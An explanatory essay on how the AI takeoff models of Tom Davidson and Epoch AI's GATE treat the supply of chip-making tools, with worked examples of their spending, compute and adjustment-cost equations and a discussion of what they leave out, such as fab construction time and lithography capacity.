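# What AI takeoff models assume about how fast chip-making equipment supply can grow

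## Why does an AI takeoff model need an assumption about chip-making tools?

An AI takeoff model is a set of equations for estimating how quickly artificial intelligence could go from automating a modest share of human work to automating nearly all of it. That period is the takeoff. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, measures it in years: from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate 100%. His simulations give a median of about three years, with a tenth of the runs under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5. (He leaves out runs in which full automation does not arrive by 2100.)

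Later modellers reused much of this framework. *GATE* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, adds Davidson's link between computing power and the share of tasks AI can do to a standard model of economic growth. In the model, an imaginary planner divides world output each year among consumption, ordinary capital, AI hardware and research.

Both models treat computing power as the main input to AI progress, so both have to represent how spending becomes computing power. Computing power requires chips, which are made in factories full of machines that few firms know how to build. A modeller who leaves these machines out implicitly assumes that they will be available whenever someone pays for them.

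### The loop that the models share

The compute stock is all the AI computing hardware in service. Modellers usually measure it by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it can perform in a year. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. If a better training method gets the same result from half the operations, effective compute doubles without any new chips. *GATE* cites studies finding that the number of operations needed for a given benchmark score halves roughly every 9 to 16 months.

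In Epoch AI's *GATE* model (2025), firms buy chips, which adds to the stock of compute. They use part of that stock to train larger models, which can do more kinds of work, and the rest to run copies of existing models, which do more of each kind. The model's plain-language introduction calls these copies "digital workers". Their output raises the world's income, and some of the increase is spent on more chips. AI systems also contribute more directly by doing research on chips and algorithms, so that each dollar buys more operations and each operation achieves more. Better algorithms improve the output of chips already in use, while better chip designs affect only chips bought later.

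In the best-guess scenario of Davidson's Open Philanthropy report, takeoff lasts about twelve years if human investment alone drives progress, but about five if AI automation also feeds back into research and output.

It also produces enormous hardware budgets. In Epoch AI's simulations, investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, roughly fifty times its level when the model came out. With the default settings, the planner immediately allocates 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI development, which Epoch lists among the model's unrealistic predictions. If chips were available in any quantity at a constant price, a fifty-fold rise in hardware spending would buy fifty times as many new chips in the same year. So a takeoff model needs a rule limiting how fast spending can become hardware, and that rule has to include the modeller's assumptions about chip-making tools.

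### One dollar, from the data centre to the mirror

For a small buyer, converting money into computation is simple. *GATE* uses Nvidia's H100 chip as a benchmark. The chip costs about $30,000 and performs around 10^15 operations a second, so one dollar buys roughly 10^18 operations a year. A company that wants many thousands of chips must also pay for a data centre with cooling, power delivery and fast connections between the chips, and the building and its electricity supply must be in place before the chips can run.

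Part of the dollar goes to the chip's designer, such as Nvidia, which usually pays another firm, such as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, to print the design on silicon wafers. The wafers are then cut into chips, which are packaged with memory. Making more chips of a given design therefore requires more finished wafers, packaging lines and memory.

Wafers are printed in factories called fabs, and once the existing fabs are full, producing more wafers requires building new ones. In John VerWey's sample of 635 fab projects between 1990 and 2020, which Epoch uses in *GATE*, fabs took an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production, depending on the region.

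A fab can't make chips without lithography tools, which use light to print the circuit pattern, and tools that etch material away or deposit it in thin layers. The most advanced chips need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV's Future Looks Even Brighter* describes order backlogs of several years that hold back new EUV production lines, and says ASML allocates its most advanced models to leading chipmakers years ahead. According to a post on SemiWiki, an industry forum and so a weaker source, a gigawatt of leading AI chips takes tens of thousands of wafers and millions of lithography steps, which works out to roughly a hundred steps per wafer.

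ASML in turn depends on its own suppliers. Carl Zeiss SMT, a German company, provides the precision optics in every EUV machine. If ASML wants to ship many more machines, Zeiss has to make more mirrors, and beyond some point Zeiss will also need new workshops and newly trained people.

The delays in this chain can overlap when firms see demand coming. A chipmaker can order tools while builders are still putting up the fab, and ASML can order optics before it has a buyer for the finished machine. When demand jumps unexpectedly, the lowest stage does not start to expand until the news has passed down the whole chain. Even then, a tenfold rise in data centre spending can for some time produce less than a tenfold rise in orders for lithography machines, because each firm in between keeps part of the money, and scarcity lets it keep more.

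People disagree about which stage will hold the others back, and the limiting stage changes over time. One chapter of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's March 2026 interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel is headed with the claim that ASML will be "the #1 constraint for AI compute scaling by 2030". If that is right, the supply of chip-making tools would limit a takeoff in the 2030s even if data centres and electricity had kept pace.

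### Four sources of new compute

More AI compute does not always require more tools. The yearly addition to the compute stock is a product of four numbers:

new compute per year = installed tools × wafers per tool × operations per wafer × AI's share of wafers

Suppose, with invented figures, that in one year fabs install 10% more tools, process 5% more wafers per tool, and make chips that give 30% more operations per wafer, while AI's share of all wafers rises by a fifth. The amount of new AI compute produced per year then grows by 80%. Without the extra tools, it would still grow by 64%.

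Only growth in installed tools depends on tool supply, the yearly output of the toolmakers. Because fabs use a machine for many years, the installed base can grow even when tool supply does not. If 300 machines are in service and toolmakers ship a steady 50 a year, the base grows by 17% in the first year, ignoring machines that wear out. That percentage shrinks as the base gets larger unless tool output rises.

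The other three sources are also limited. AI's share of wafers can grow at most tenfold from a starting point of 10%. Chipmakers can process more wafers per tool by cutting idle time and speeding up each step, but a tool can run for only so many hours a year. Operations per wafer have the most room to grow, since designers can keep improving chips. But this growth also depends partly on tools. Davidson notes in his Open Philanthropy report that producing a better chip sometimes means upgrading a fab or building a new one.

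In takeoff models, a developer can also put a larger fraction of the world's existing AI chips on a single training run. This resembles a fifth source but adds no compute, because the resulting model is more capable without fabs producing any extra wafers. Davidson expects a good part of the early growth in training runs to come from this, so takeoff in his model can start fast even if chip production grows slowly.

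### Three ways to write down a limit on supply

Modellers have three basic devices for representing the supply chain without describing it stage by stage.

An adjustment cost is the extra cost of expanding a stock quickly, and it rises with the speed of expansion. Buyers can get as much hardware as they want this year if they pay a higher price. The price multiple is total spending divided by what the same hardware would cost without adjustment costs.

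Time to build is the delay between paying for capacity and getting its first output. Extra money may not shorten it at all.

The crudest approach is to fix the growth path in advance. The modeller picks a growth rate based on history, and supply or spending grows at that rate regardless of how much buyers would be willing to pay.

Suppose an industry sells 100 units of compute a year at $1 each, and then its buyers' yearly budget jumps from $100 to $1,000 and stays there. Supply responds differently in each version of the assumption. In the adjustment-cost version, the price per unit rises in proportion to the ratio of this year's purchases to last year's, so tripling the quantity triples the price. In the time-to-build version, new capacity starts producing two years after buyers pay for it. In the fixed-path version, output doubles every three years.

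| Year after the jump | Units sold: adjustment cost | Units sold: two-year time to build | Units sold: fixed path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 316 | 100 | 126 |
| 2 | 562 | 100 | 159 |
| 3 | 750 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 4 | 866 | 1,000 | 252 |
| 5 | 931 | 1,000 | 317 |

With an adjustment cost, the tenfold budget buys about three times as much hardware in the first year, at a price multiple of 3.2. The multiple then falls because the industry is larger and the same purchases no longer require a sudden expansion. With a time-to-build delay, supply stays at 100 units for the first two years, though buyers may bid up the price, and then catches up with demand all at once. On the fixed path, output takes ten years to reach 1,000 units.

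The adjustment-cost and time-to-build versions deliver similar totals over five years, 3,425 and 3,200 units respectively, but over the first two years they deliver 879 and 200. That early difference would hardly matter for a forecast of the 2050s, but a two-year delay covers most of a takeoff with a median length of three years.

The three versions differ more if the budget rises a hundredfold. The industry with an adjustment cost then sells 1,000 units in the first year, while the other two still sell 100 and 126. Under an adjustment cost, a sufficiently rich or determined buyer can always get more hardware now, and AI takeoff might produce such a buyer. Whether this is realistic depends on what is scarce. More money can buy overtime, air freight or another customer's place in the queue, but it does much less to shorten the months it takes to make and test a large mirror.

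Foresight makes this difference somewhat smaller. If buyers had expected the jump and paid for capacity two years ahead, the delay would not have held them back. The planner in the basic version of *GATE* has perfect foresight and starts investing before AI earns much, so even a strict delay would matter less in that model than it would if AI progress came as a surprise.

### Neither model has a variable for tools

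The two main takeoff models have no variable for the number of lithography machines or the capacity of the firms that make them. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the online documentation of Davidson's model, sets out three production functions (equations that calculate output from inputs), one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Their inputs are capital, labour, effective compute, the level of automation and general productivity. The model does not treat toolmaking as a separate stage, and its growth in chip production comes mainly from a path for chip spending that Davidson chose based on historical comparisons.

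Epoch's model has an adjustment cost instead. *GATE* cites lithography machines as one of the reasons for making that cost steep, and fab construction times as a reason for the timescale over which it applies. Neither appears as a quantity in the equations. Epoch has in effect used evidence about a delay to set a cost, so in its model enough money can overcome a wait that in VerWey's data was the time construction took.

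Each model's assumption about tools therefore has to be inferred from its broader parameters for spending and compute. More than one answer is possible, because the same growth in AI chips can place very different demands on toolmakers. For example, AI chip purchases might double every three years, with constant prices and no improvement in the chips. If AI chips start out using a tenth of the suitable wafers, manufacturers can shift the rest to AI and sustain that pace for about ten years without additional tools. If AI chips already use nearly all of those wafers, the number of installed tools, or the number of wafers each tool processes, has to start growing by 26% a year immediately.

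## How does Davidson's takeoff model let chip production grow?

Tom Davidson's central guess is that the world could double chip production every three years, the same pace as in that example, once governments and companies recognize AI's value. He bases this on historical comparisons, including the growth of chipmakers and the increase in munitions output during the Second World War.

The figure is one input to a simulation that Davidson calls the Full Takeoff Model. Epoch AI wrote the code and, in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, introduced a website where anyone can change the inputs and rerun the simulation.

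### From a training requirement to a three-year takeoff

Davidson starts with a central guess that training AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10^36 FLOP, using the algorithms of 2020. The largest publicly known training run in mid-2022 used about 3 × 10^24, hundreds of billions of times less. He guesses that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks would need 10^32. Takeoff is then roughly the time developers need to scale up their largest training run by the gap between these two requirements, a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude (OOMs).

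The evidence for a gap of four OOMs is weak. Davidson guesses that two more improvements as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 (early OpenAI language models) would lead from AI that can do 20% of language tasks to AI that can do all of them, which suggests a gap of four or five OOMs. The relation between brain size and IQ in humans suggests about two. He considers anything from one to eight possible. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer objected that some of these figures are lower bounds, so averaging them makes the gap look too small. A wider gap would give growth in chip production more years to affect takeoff.

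Developers can cross the gap in three ways, which multiply together:

effective compute in the largest run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

Davidson splits the last term further, into the world's spending on chips and the share of the world's computing power that goes to the largest run. He states growth rates as continuously compounded rates, which lets him add them. A rate of 22% means growth of 25% over a year and a doubling in a little over three years. The rates below follow the same convention and are the ones he expects from human investment alone, after the world has "woken up" to AI's value.

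| Quantity | Growth rate after wake-up | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World spending on chips | 22% | TSMC's revenue, wartime munitions, time to build a fab |
| Share of the world's compute in the largest run | 75%, up to a limit | Growth of training runs in 2012–2018 |
| FLOP per dollar | About 25% at first, eventually up to 88% | Graphics-processor prices and semiconductor research budgets |
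| Software efficiency | 31% | Numbers of machine-learning authors and measured gains in algorithms |

At these combined rates, the biggest training run grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year, slowing to about 0.4 once its share of the world's compute reaches its limit. Crossing four OOMs therefore takes about eight years if AI doesn't speed up its own development.

Chip production contributes only about 0.8 orders of magnitude of this, because spending that grows 22% a year rises about sixfold in eight years. The growing share contributes one order of magnitude, better software about 1.1, and better chips roughly the rest.

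The full simulation adds complications that lengthen takeoff from eight years to twelve. These include a delay before better chips reach buyers, the difference between yearly chip output and the total stock of chips, and a penalty for having many researchers work in parallel. Including AI's contribution to research and output then shortens takeoff to five years.

The median of about three years comes from 10,000 runs with randomly drawn inputs. Davidson redraws any combination in which the AI of the time could already automate more than 1% of the economy, or more than 5% of AI research and development, and this shrinks the median gap to 3.3 OOMs. Many draws also make that research easier to automate than other work, which shortens takeoff further. (The online *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years, against 2.9 in the Open Philanthropy summary.)

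### Why 22%?

Wake-up is when powerful governments, militaries and large technology companies realise that AI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the world economy. In the simulation, this happens when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, according to the main text of the Open Philanthropy summary, or 3%, according to a footnote. Takeoff starts at 20%, so the post-wake-up rates apply throughout takeoff in either case.

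Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* roughly projects that, in the years before wake-up, spending on discrete graphics processors, the kind of chip that runs most AI, will grow about 20% a year from 2022, reaching five times its starting level by 2030. So wake-up hardly changes how fast the world adds these chips. It has a larger effect on hardware research spending, whose growth rises from about 4% to 17% a year, and on the size of the largest training run.

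He is frank about the quality of the post-wake-up figures, calling them "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". For chip spending, he considered these:

| Evidence | Growth rate | Range Davidson took from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue of the semiconductor industry | 6% (2012–20), 18% (2018–20) | 5–20% |
| Revenue of TSMC | 14% (2011–21), 29% (2019–21) | 15–30% |
| Munitions output in the Second World War | Mostly 20–45% | 20–30% |
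| Time to build a fab, 2 to 5 years | 14–35% | 10–25% |

He left out the industry-wide revenue figures because weak demand could explain them, and averaged the midpoints of the other three ranges to get 22%. He would be surprised if the true figure were below 10%, which seems too low for a world doing its best to make chips, or above 40%, which would mean doubling an extremely complicated production process in less than 21 months.

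Three of the four rows in the table come from the semiconductor industry's history. Without the fourth, wartime munitions, the average would be 20%, so that row barely affects the central guess. It affects the upper limit more, since none of the chip industry growth rates in the table reaches 40%.

TSMC's record is probably the most useful evidence here, but Davidson points out that a single company can grow by taking customers and staff from its rivals in a way the whole industry can't. He expects much stronger demand after wake-up to make up for this. Revenue can also rise because prices do, but he doubts that this explains most of TSMC's growth, because its capital spending grew even faster, at 35% between 2018 and 2022. But its workforce grew at only 8%, and he would be surprised if a company could raise output by 30% a year for very long without hiring faster than that.

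The munitions figures come from countries that often refitted existing factories. Chipmakers could not do that for the most advanced chips, so Davidson used a lower range than the historical one. He gave little weight to the AI chip market's growth rate of about 30% because much of that growth probably came from making AI chips in place of other chips.

The fab row also depends on the assumption that the number of fabs doubles in the time it takes to build one. Davidson imagines each existing fab supporting one new fab with its expertise while the new staff train, and he calls the assumption aggressive. The growth rate depends on how many fabs the industry starts at once as well as on how long each takes to build. If every fab takes three years, capacity could still grow by 10% a year or by 50%. The supply of tools would partly determine how many fabs the industry can start.

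None of this evidence measures toolmakers' output. Davidson's evidence on research spending does include ASML, whose research budget he notes grew at 17% between 2016 and 2021, but a company's research budget is a poor guide to how many machines it can ship.

It makes sense to read the 22% growth in spending as a guess about production capacity. Davidson believes that after wake-up, the world's ability to design and make chips will hold AI back, rather than willingness to pay. He therefore interprets "spending" as something like the number of chips in the world, and FLOP per dollar as the performance of each chip, ignoring the higher prices that scarce chips would command. In a real shortage, those prices would make spending grow faster than 22%, while the number of chips would not.

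### The ceiling and the share for training

Spending on chips stops rising faster than the economy when it reaches 10% of world output, or about $10 trillion a year at the time of writing. Davidson reasons from wages. About 60% of world income goes to human workers, and if AI did the work of human brains, people might pay a similar share to rent the chips. He cuts this to 10% because running AI has other costs, and because a shortage of physical inputs might make AI labour less valuable. (The *Takeoff speeds report* is inconsistent here: the explanation of the 10% starts by asking "Why 30%?", and a later footnote also uses 30%.)

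Nothing in the history of the semiconductor industry supports this ceiling, but it rarely affects the results because the model usually reaches full automation first. Davidson put the market for AI chips at about $20 billion. At a steady 22% a year, the market would take 28 years to grow to $10 trillion.

The share of compute that goes to the largest training run matters much more. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated for Davidson that the world's discrete graphics processors could do about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year of continuous use, or ten times as much including the slower processors in phones and other devices. Davidson thinks one training run could realistically use about 10% of the total, for example by running 30% of the chips for four months. In 2022, that left room for the largest run to grow by three or four orders of magnitude without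 any increase in the world's computing power. He expected that room to shrink to one or two orders of magnitude by 2030.

Between 2012 and 2018, the largest run's share grew at about 150%, a tenfold rise every 18 months. Davidson expects slower growth after wake-up because it is hard to spread one training run efficiently over so many chips. In his detailed discussion, he guesses a tenfold rise every two years, or about 110%, and finds anything from 55% to 450% conceivable. The totals use 75%, a tenfold rise every three years.

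The model's account of compute supply sets no separate growth rate for AI's share of chip production. Davidson lists the difficulty of switching production from other chips to AI chips as one of the uncertainties about the training share, and guesses that the switch would be easier for graphics processors than for ordinary ones. If the switch went quickly, he writes, one large buyer could make a deal with TSMC or Nvidia for most of a year's output and train a model with a hundred times as much compute as any before it. If the gap were only two orders of magnitude, that purchase could take AI across it without any more lithography machines.

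### What the one-year delay holds back

The simulation assumes a one-year delay between designing a better chip and releasing it commercially. Davidson's most optimistic setting is no delay, for improvements that chipmakers can print on their existing lines. His most pessimistic is 2.5 years, his estimate of how long it takes to build a new fab.

This delay slows improvements in chip quality but doesn't limit the number of chips. When spending doubles, buyers immediately get twice as many chips, though these don't yet benefit from the latest research. The only parameter that uses fab construction time directly as a delay therefore doesn't slow the expansion of production, where one would expect construction time to matter most.

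A better chip also takes time to change the stock after its release. For Lohn's estimate, Davidson assumed that the stock was twice a year's production. Suppose 200 chips are in service and factories make 125 more in a year, all of a new design that is 26% faster (one year's progress if FLOP per dollar doubles every three years). If no old chips are scrapped, the new ones provide 44% of all operations at the end of the year, but the average chip in service is only about 10% faster. Similarly, if yearly production starts to grow faster, the stock takes time to reach the new growth rate, which Davidson says makes takeoff slightly slower in the simulation.

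In an online discussion, a commenter asked Davidson whether the model had another delay for making hundreds of thousands of copies of a new chip and building a supercomputer from them. He replied that it had no additional parameter, but that a new chip still takes months or years after release to provide a significant fraction of the world's computing power.

The same commenter then asked whether new fabs could take much longer than estimated if hardware improved very quickly, because toolmakers would have to build factories to make the fabs' machines. Davidson agreed, explaining that the one-year delay was an average over improvements that do and don't require new fabs. He also agreed that longer delays would make software more important relative to hardware.

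If some improvements need no waiting and the others need a new fab, which takes 2.5 years, an average wait of one year implies that roughly 40% of improvements need new fabs. If construction by toolmakers doubled the wait for a fab to five years, the average wait would rise to two years.

But raising the delay to two years would address only part of the commenter's point. Toolmakers who first have to build factories can't equip new fabs at whatever pace the spending path requires, so the objection should also apply to the 22%, which neither of them brought up.

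### Following one dollar

Suppose that, after wake-up, AI raises world output by $100 while chips account for 1% of world spending (an invented figure). Spending on chips then rises by $1. At the H100's price, that dollar buys hardware that can perform about 10^18 operations a year. The model adds this hardware to the stock without a wait for toolmakers to supply more equipment and without a rise in chip prices.

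Developers can use up to a tenth of the chip stock for the largest training run. After wake-up, they quickly raise the share used to run AI systems for software research to about a fifth. Much of the rest runs AI systems that do hardware research or other work in the economy. Larger training runs and better software allow AI to automate more tasks, which raises world output, and some of this extra output goes toward buying more chips.

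The model's user sets the path of the spending share in advance, so buyers can't add money to this loop by choosing to spend more. Extra money for chips has to come from a larger economy.

Spending on hardware research takes effect more slowly. It adds to the industry's cumulative research spending, and each doubling of that total gives about 5.2 doublings of FLOP per dollar. Davidson calculated this by comparing research spending across the semiconductor industry with the gains in graphics processors' FLOP per dollar between 2006 and 2022. The figure was about 7 before 2008 and 4.3 in the decade after when calculated from performance data not limited to graphics processors, and he assumes it will keep falling as chips approach physical limits.

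Cumulative research spending takes a long time to double because past spending is large compared with any one year's budget. Even if the growth rate of annual spending jumps from 5% to 17%, the cumulative total takes about eight years to start growing faster than 10% a year. Extra money for human research therefore improves chips only a little during a five-year takeoff, and most of the acceleration in chip quality has to come from AI doing the research.

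The user sets the one-year delay before the simulation starts, and AI does not shorten it. Davidson writes in the Open Philanthropy summary that AI could raise the throughput of fabs and speed up the construction of new ones, an idea he develops in later work. The 2023 model has no separate equation for these gains. In the model, AI affects chip supply by improving designs and enlarging the economy that pays for chips.

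Economic growth adds much more to the growth of chip spending near full automation. When the economy grows at its normal 3% a year, 22% growth in chip spending means that the share of output going to chips grows at about 19%. Faster economic growth is added to that 19%. In the median results, two years before full automation, world output is doubling every 2.4 years, a growth rate of 29%. Chip spending therefore grows at 48%, already more than the 40% that Davidson said would surprise him. One year later, output is doubling every 0.7 years and chip spending is growing at close to 120%.

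Davidson warns that the model's growth rates for output are too high because it ignores delays in putting AI to use. But his estimated limit on chip production applies only while the economy grows at roughly its usual pace. After that, the model lets chip production speed up with the rest of the economy, whether or not the necessary chip-making equipment has been built.

The closest variable to chip-making equipment in the equations is capital, which covers machines and equipment of every kind. Some tasks require capital, whether humans or AI do them. Davidson guesses that unlimited AI workers with no additional capital would raise world output about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. So a lack of equipment can slow both the economy that pays for chips and the research that improves them. It doesn't directly limit the number of chips, which the simulation calculates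 from spending and FLOP per dollar. The model also doesn't distinguish between kinds of capital, so a shortage of lithography machines has the same effect as a shortage of trucks and offices.

### Other objections to the hardware side

Another commenter asked how the model handled the costs of energy, semiconductors and silicon. Davidson answered that it included them only as far as past trends in FLOP per dollar already reflected them. Those trends come from an industry that was expanding at an ordinary pace, so we can't tell from them how much the prices of wafers and machines would rise during a much faster expansion. Davidson partly accepts this point in a footnote to the *Takeoff speeds report*, writing that heavy demand could push chip prices back up, depending on how quickly production can grow, but he had not analysed the size of the effect.

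The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* was more concerned about the delay between inventing a technology and using it. Growth can accelerate without limit only if that delay shrinks towards zero, so the reviewer wanted Davidson either to model the delays or to explain why they would disappear. Davidson expects delays in the wider economy, but he thinks they will be short in AI research and chip production because firms there don't deal with the public, and so face fewer regulations and less resistance from distrustful customers. This is a reasonable answer about how soon chipmakers will start using AI, but it doesn't address how long they need to build and equip a factory.

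Davidson also raises the objection that current chip technology may be close to its physical limits. He did not study the technology in detail, and relies on the historical relation between research spending and results. In his model, though, each improvement is already harder to find than the last, and increasingly so as chips get better. He adds that an entirely new kind of hardware might improve faster than current chips. But it might well need new tools, and he doesn't say how long toolmakers would take to supply them.

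He also calls it a significant weakness that investors in the model spend more after wake-up without weighing costs against expected profits. If AI companies failed to capture much of the value they created, they might be unable to pay for training runs above, say, $5 billion. A lack of money would then slow takeoff, and chipmakers might have more tools than they needed.

The reviewer suggested testing the model by starting it in 2012 and comparing its output with the next ten years of AI progress, but acknowledged that Davidson had probably fitted some parameters to those years. The test would reveal little about the model's chip supply assumptions, because the 22% describes what the industry could do after wake-up, which by Davidson's definition had not happened by 2022.

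## How does GATE price a rapid expansion of compute?

In Davidson's model, the user sets the path of chip spending before the simulation starts. In Epoch AI's *GATE*, a planner chooses how much to spend each year and could choose an enormous amount in the first year. The main restraint is that hardware gets more expensive the faster the stock of compute grows. Two parameters in the cost equation must account for everything that makes fabs, packaging lines and lithography machines slow to add.

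### What the planner chooses

World output starts at $110 trillion a year in *GATE*. The planner divides it between consumption and the different kinds of investment, and divides the compute stock between training new models and running existing ones. The planner aims to maximize the value of a representative household's consumption over time, discounting later consumption by 5% a year.

Epoch's software finds the plan by gradient descent. It starts with a guess at the decisions for every year, typically 160 of them, and repeatedly adjusts those decisions to improve the household's welfare. In the basic version, the planner therefore knows from the first year how much compute full automation will require and how much it will be worth.

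Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, estimate that the world pays about $50 trillion a year for labour, much of which AI would capture under full automation. If buying hardware faster brings full automation forward by a year, it can be worthwhile even at ten times the ordinary price of chips.

### The two equations

The compute stock grows when the planner buys hardware and shrinks as hardware wears out:

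dQ/dt = I_q H − δ Q

The other equation gives the total cost of the purchases:

I_Q = Q / (χ a H) × ((a I_q H / Q + 1)^χ − 1)

| Symbol | Meaning | Default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q | Compute stock, in FLOP a year | See below |
| H | Hardware efficiency, in FLOP a year per dollar | 10^18 at the start |
| I_Q | What the planner actually spends on hardware in a year | $200 billion at the start |
| I_q | What the same hardware would cost without adjustment costs | Follows from I_Q |
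| χ | Exponent: how steeply costs rise with the speed of expansion | 4 (range 3 to 5) |
| a | Adjustment timescale, in years | 2 (range 1 to 4) |
| δ | Depreciation: the share of the stock that wears out in a year | 0.3 |

In GATE, the planner spends I_Q on hardware, but the hardware stock grows only by what I_q would have bought at ordinary prices. The planner therefore pays I_Q / I_q times the ordinary price.

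The equation becomes easier to read in terms of gross growth, x = I_q H / Q, which is the year's new hardware as a share of the existing stock. Replacing the whole stock at ordinary prices would cost Q/H. Dividing the planner's spending by that amount gives:

spending ÷ ordinary value of the stock = ((a x + 1)^χ − 1) / (χ a)

Suppose the planner only replaces worn-out hardware, so x is 0.3. With the default settings, a x + 1 is 1.6, and 1.6 to the fourth power is about 6.55. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 8 gives 0.69, so the planner spends 69% of the stock's ordinary value to get hardware worth 30% of it. Dividing 0.69 by x gives a price multiple of 2.3.

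| Gross growth x | Net growth | Spending ÷ ordinary value of the stock | Price multiple | Cost of one more unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0.7 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 1.9 | 3.8 | 8 |
| 1.0 | 70% | 10 | 10 | 27 |
| 1.5 | 120% | 32 | 21 | 64 |

Net growth of 70% a year doubles the stock every year if compounded continuously, but increases it by 70% a year in the one-year steps that Epoch's software uses by default.

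The last column shows the cost of a little more hardware, given what the planner has already bought that year, again in multiples of the ordinary price. This column matters most for the planner's decision, because the planner keeps buying until that cost exceeds the benefit of more compute. When the stock is growing at a net 70% a year, hardware worth one more dollar at the ordinary price costs $27. Raising purchases fivefold, from an x of 0.3 to 1.5, takes 46 times as much money.

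If χ were 2, the equation would take the quadratic form that economists often use and that *GATE* uses for ordinary capital, with spending divided by the stock's ordinary value equal to x + a x²/2. With a at its default of one year for ordinary capital, a planner who adds 30% to the stock of factories and buildings pays 1.15 times the ordinary price, half the multiple for compute.

### How much hardware does a hundredfold budget buy?

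To turn these ratios into dollars, we need the compute stock at the start of the simulation. Neither the paper nor Epoch AI's documentation of the interactive version lists this starting value for Q. The closest parameter is the compute available for running AI systems at the start of 2025, which defaults to 10^28 FLOP a year.

These figures are calculated from the published defaults, not taken from Epoch's simulation. At 10^18 FLOP a year per dollar, a stock of 10^28 FLOP a year would cost $10 billion to replace at ordinary prices. The default starting budget of $200 billion is 20 times that, and the equation gives an x of about 1.3 for it. A budget of $20 trillion gives an x of about 5.1, so spending 100 times as much buys only about four times as much new hardware.

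But 10^28 is probably too low for the whole stock. It leaves out the compute used for training. Epoch also started from two estimates of the world's AI hardware, about 10^29 and 3 × 10^29 FLOP a year, and cut them to 10^28 because developers could not realistically use all of that hardware for AI training. A larger starting stock makes a big difference to the price multiples:

| Starting stock (FLOP a year) | x from $200 billion | Price multiple | x from $20 trillion | Price multiple |
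| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^28 | 1.3 | 16 | 5.1 | 390 |
| 10^29 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 75 |
| 3 × 10^29 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 35 |

In the first row, the world spends $200 billion in 2025 on hardware that would cost about $13 billion at the ordinary price. This is hard to reconcile with how Epoch chose that price. The 10^18 figure comes from the actual price of Nvidia's H100, which already includes any premium buyers paid because chips were scarce, so charging sixteen times that price would count the scarcity twice. At the H100's price, $200 billion would have bought 2 × 10^29 FLOP a year, twenty times the assumed stock.

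In the third row, by contrast, $200 billion buys not quite enough hardware to replace what wears out, so the stock of AI compute would have been shrinking during an investment boom. A starting stock near 10^29 fits the other defaults better than either extreme, although buyers would still be paying almost four times the H100's price.

(The $200 billion is itself a loose figure. Epoch took it from the roughly $50 billion a quarter that major AI firms were spending in 2024, and allows for a fourfold error in either direction. The planner doesn't have to spend that amount in the first year, and Epoch's documentation warns that early investment in the model can be quite different from actual investment.)

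In all three rows, a budget 100 times larger buys only 4 to 6.5 times as much hardware. Once purchases are large, hardware grows with roughly the fourth root of spending, because the exponent is 4. The equation therefore sharply limits how much more hardware extra spending can buy within a single year.

### Patience makes hardware cheaper

The price increase from a rapid expansion shrinks over time because each year's purchases enlarge the stock, and the next year's price depends on purchases relative to that stock. Suppose the planner has been spending just enough to keep the stock constant, and then the hardware budget rises tenfold and stays there, with no improvement in the chips. With the default settings, the planner gets 2.9 times as much new hardware as before in the first year, 3.8 times in the second and 6.2 times in the fifth. The price multiple jumps from 2.3 to 8.0 and then falls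 to 3.7 by the fifth year. Eventually the multiple returns to 2.3, and the planner gets ten times as much new hardware as before.

In the first section's hypothetical industry with adjustment costs, a tenfold budget bought 9.3 times the original quantity by the fifth year. That industry recovered faster than the one in *GATE* because its price depended on the previous year's purchases. In *GATE*, the price depends on the whole stock, which takes longer to build up.

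Because costs rise so steeply, the planner also has a reason to start early. Buying hardware equal to the entire stock in one year costs ten times its ordinary price, while splitting the purchase equally over two years lowers the multiple to about 3.4. A planner who knows that full automation is coming will want to spread purchases over the years before it, when AI still earns little. This probably partly explains why investment in the model rises so early. But steep costs also discourage spending in any one year, so the net effect could raise or lower the first year's budget.

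### What the equation leaves out

The only hard limit on compute in *GATE* comes from the heat that computing produces, not from manufacturing. Epoch caps the usable stock at 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, which is ten orders of magnitude above 10^28 and would use about 1% of the energy the Earth gives off. Well below the cap, the planner can reach any growth rate by spending enough.

GATE also leaves out construction time, so new hardware joins the stock in the same one-year step in which the planner pays for it. In reality, it takes about two years to build one fab and start production. If the planner spent $20 trillion in each of the first two years, the stock would grow 5-fold to 22-fold in that time, depending on which starting stock we use, even without better chips.

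This growth may be possible if chipmakers can still shift many wafers from phones and laptops to AI. If AI already used most of the suitable wafers, chipmakers would need more fabs and machines within months, and a higher price might not produce any in that time.

*GATE* has no separate stock of factories or tools, so its price equation can't account for how much production capacity already exists. Suppose two worlds each have 100 units of AI compute in service, and buyers in each now want 90 new units. In the first world, chipmakers have been making 30 units a year for a long time. In the second, they made 90 last year and their factories are still running. Chipmakers in the second world can meet the demand by keeping those factories busy, while those in the first need to triple production, and toolmakers may need to ship many more machines. *GATE* applies the same price multiple, 8.4, in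 both worlds.

This is a serious omission for tool supply. A fab mostly needs new machines when it expands or changes its process, not each time it makes another batch of the same chips. Tool orders therefore depend on changes in wafer production, whereas GATE's adjustment cost depends on chip purchases relative to chips in service.

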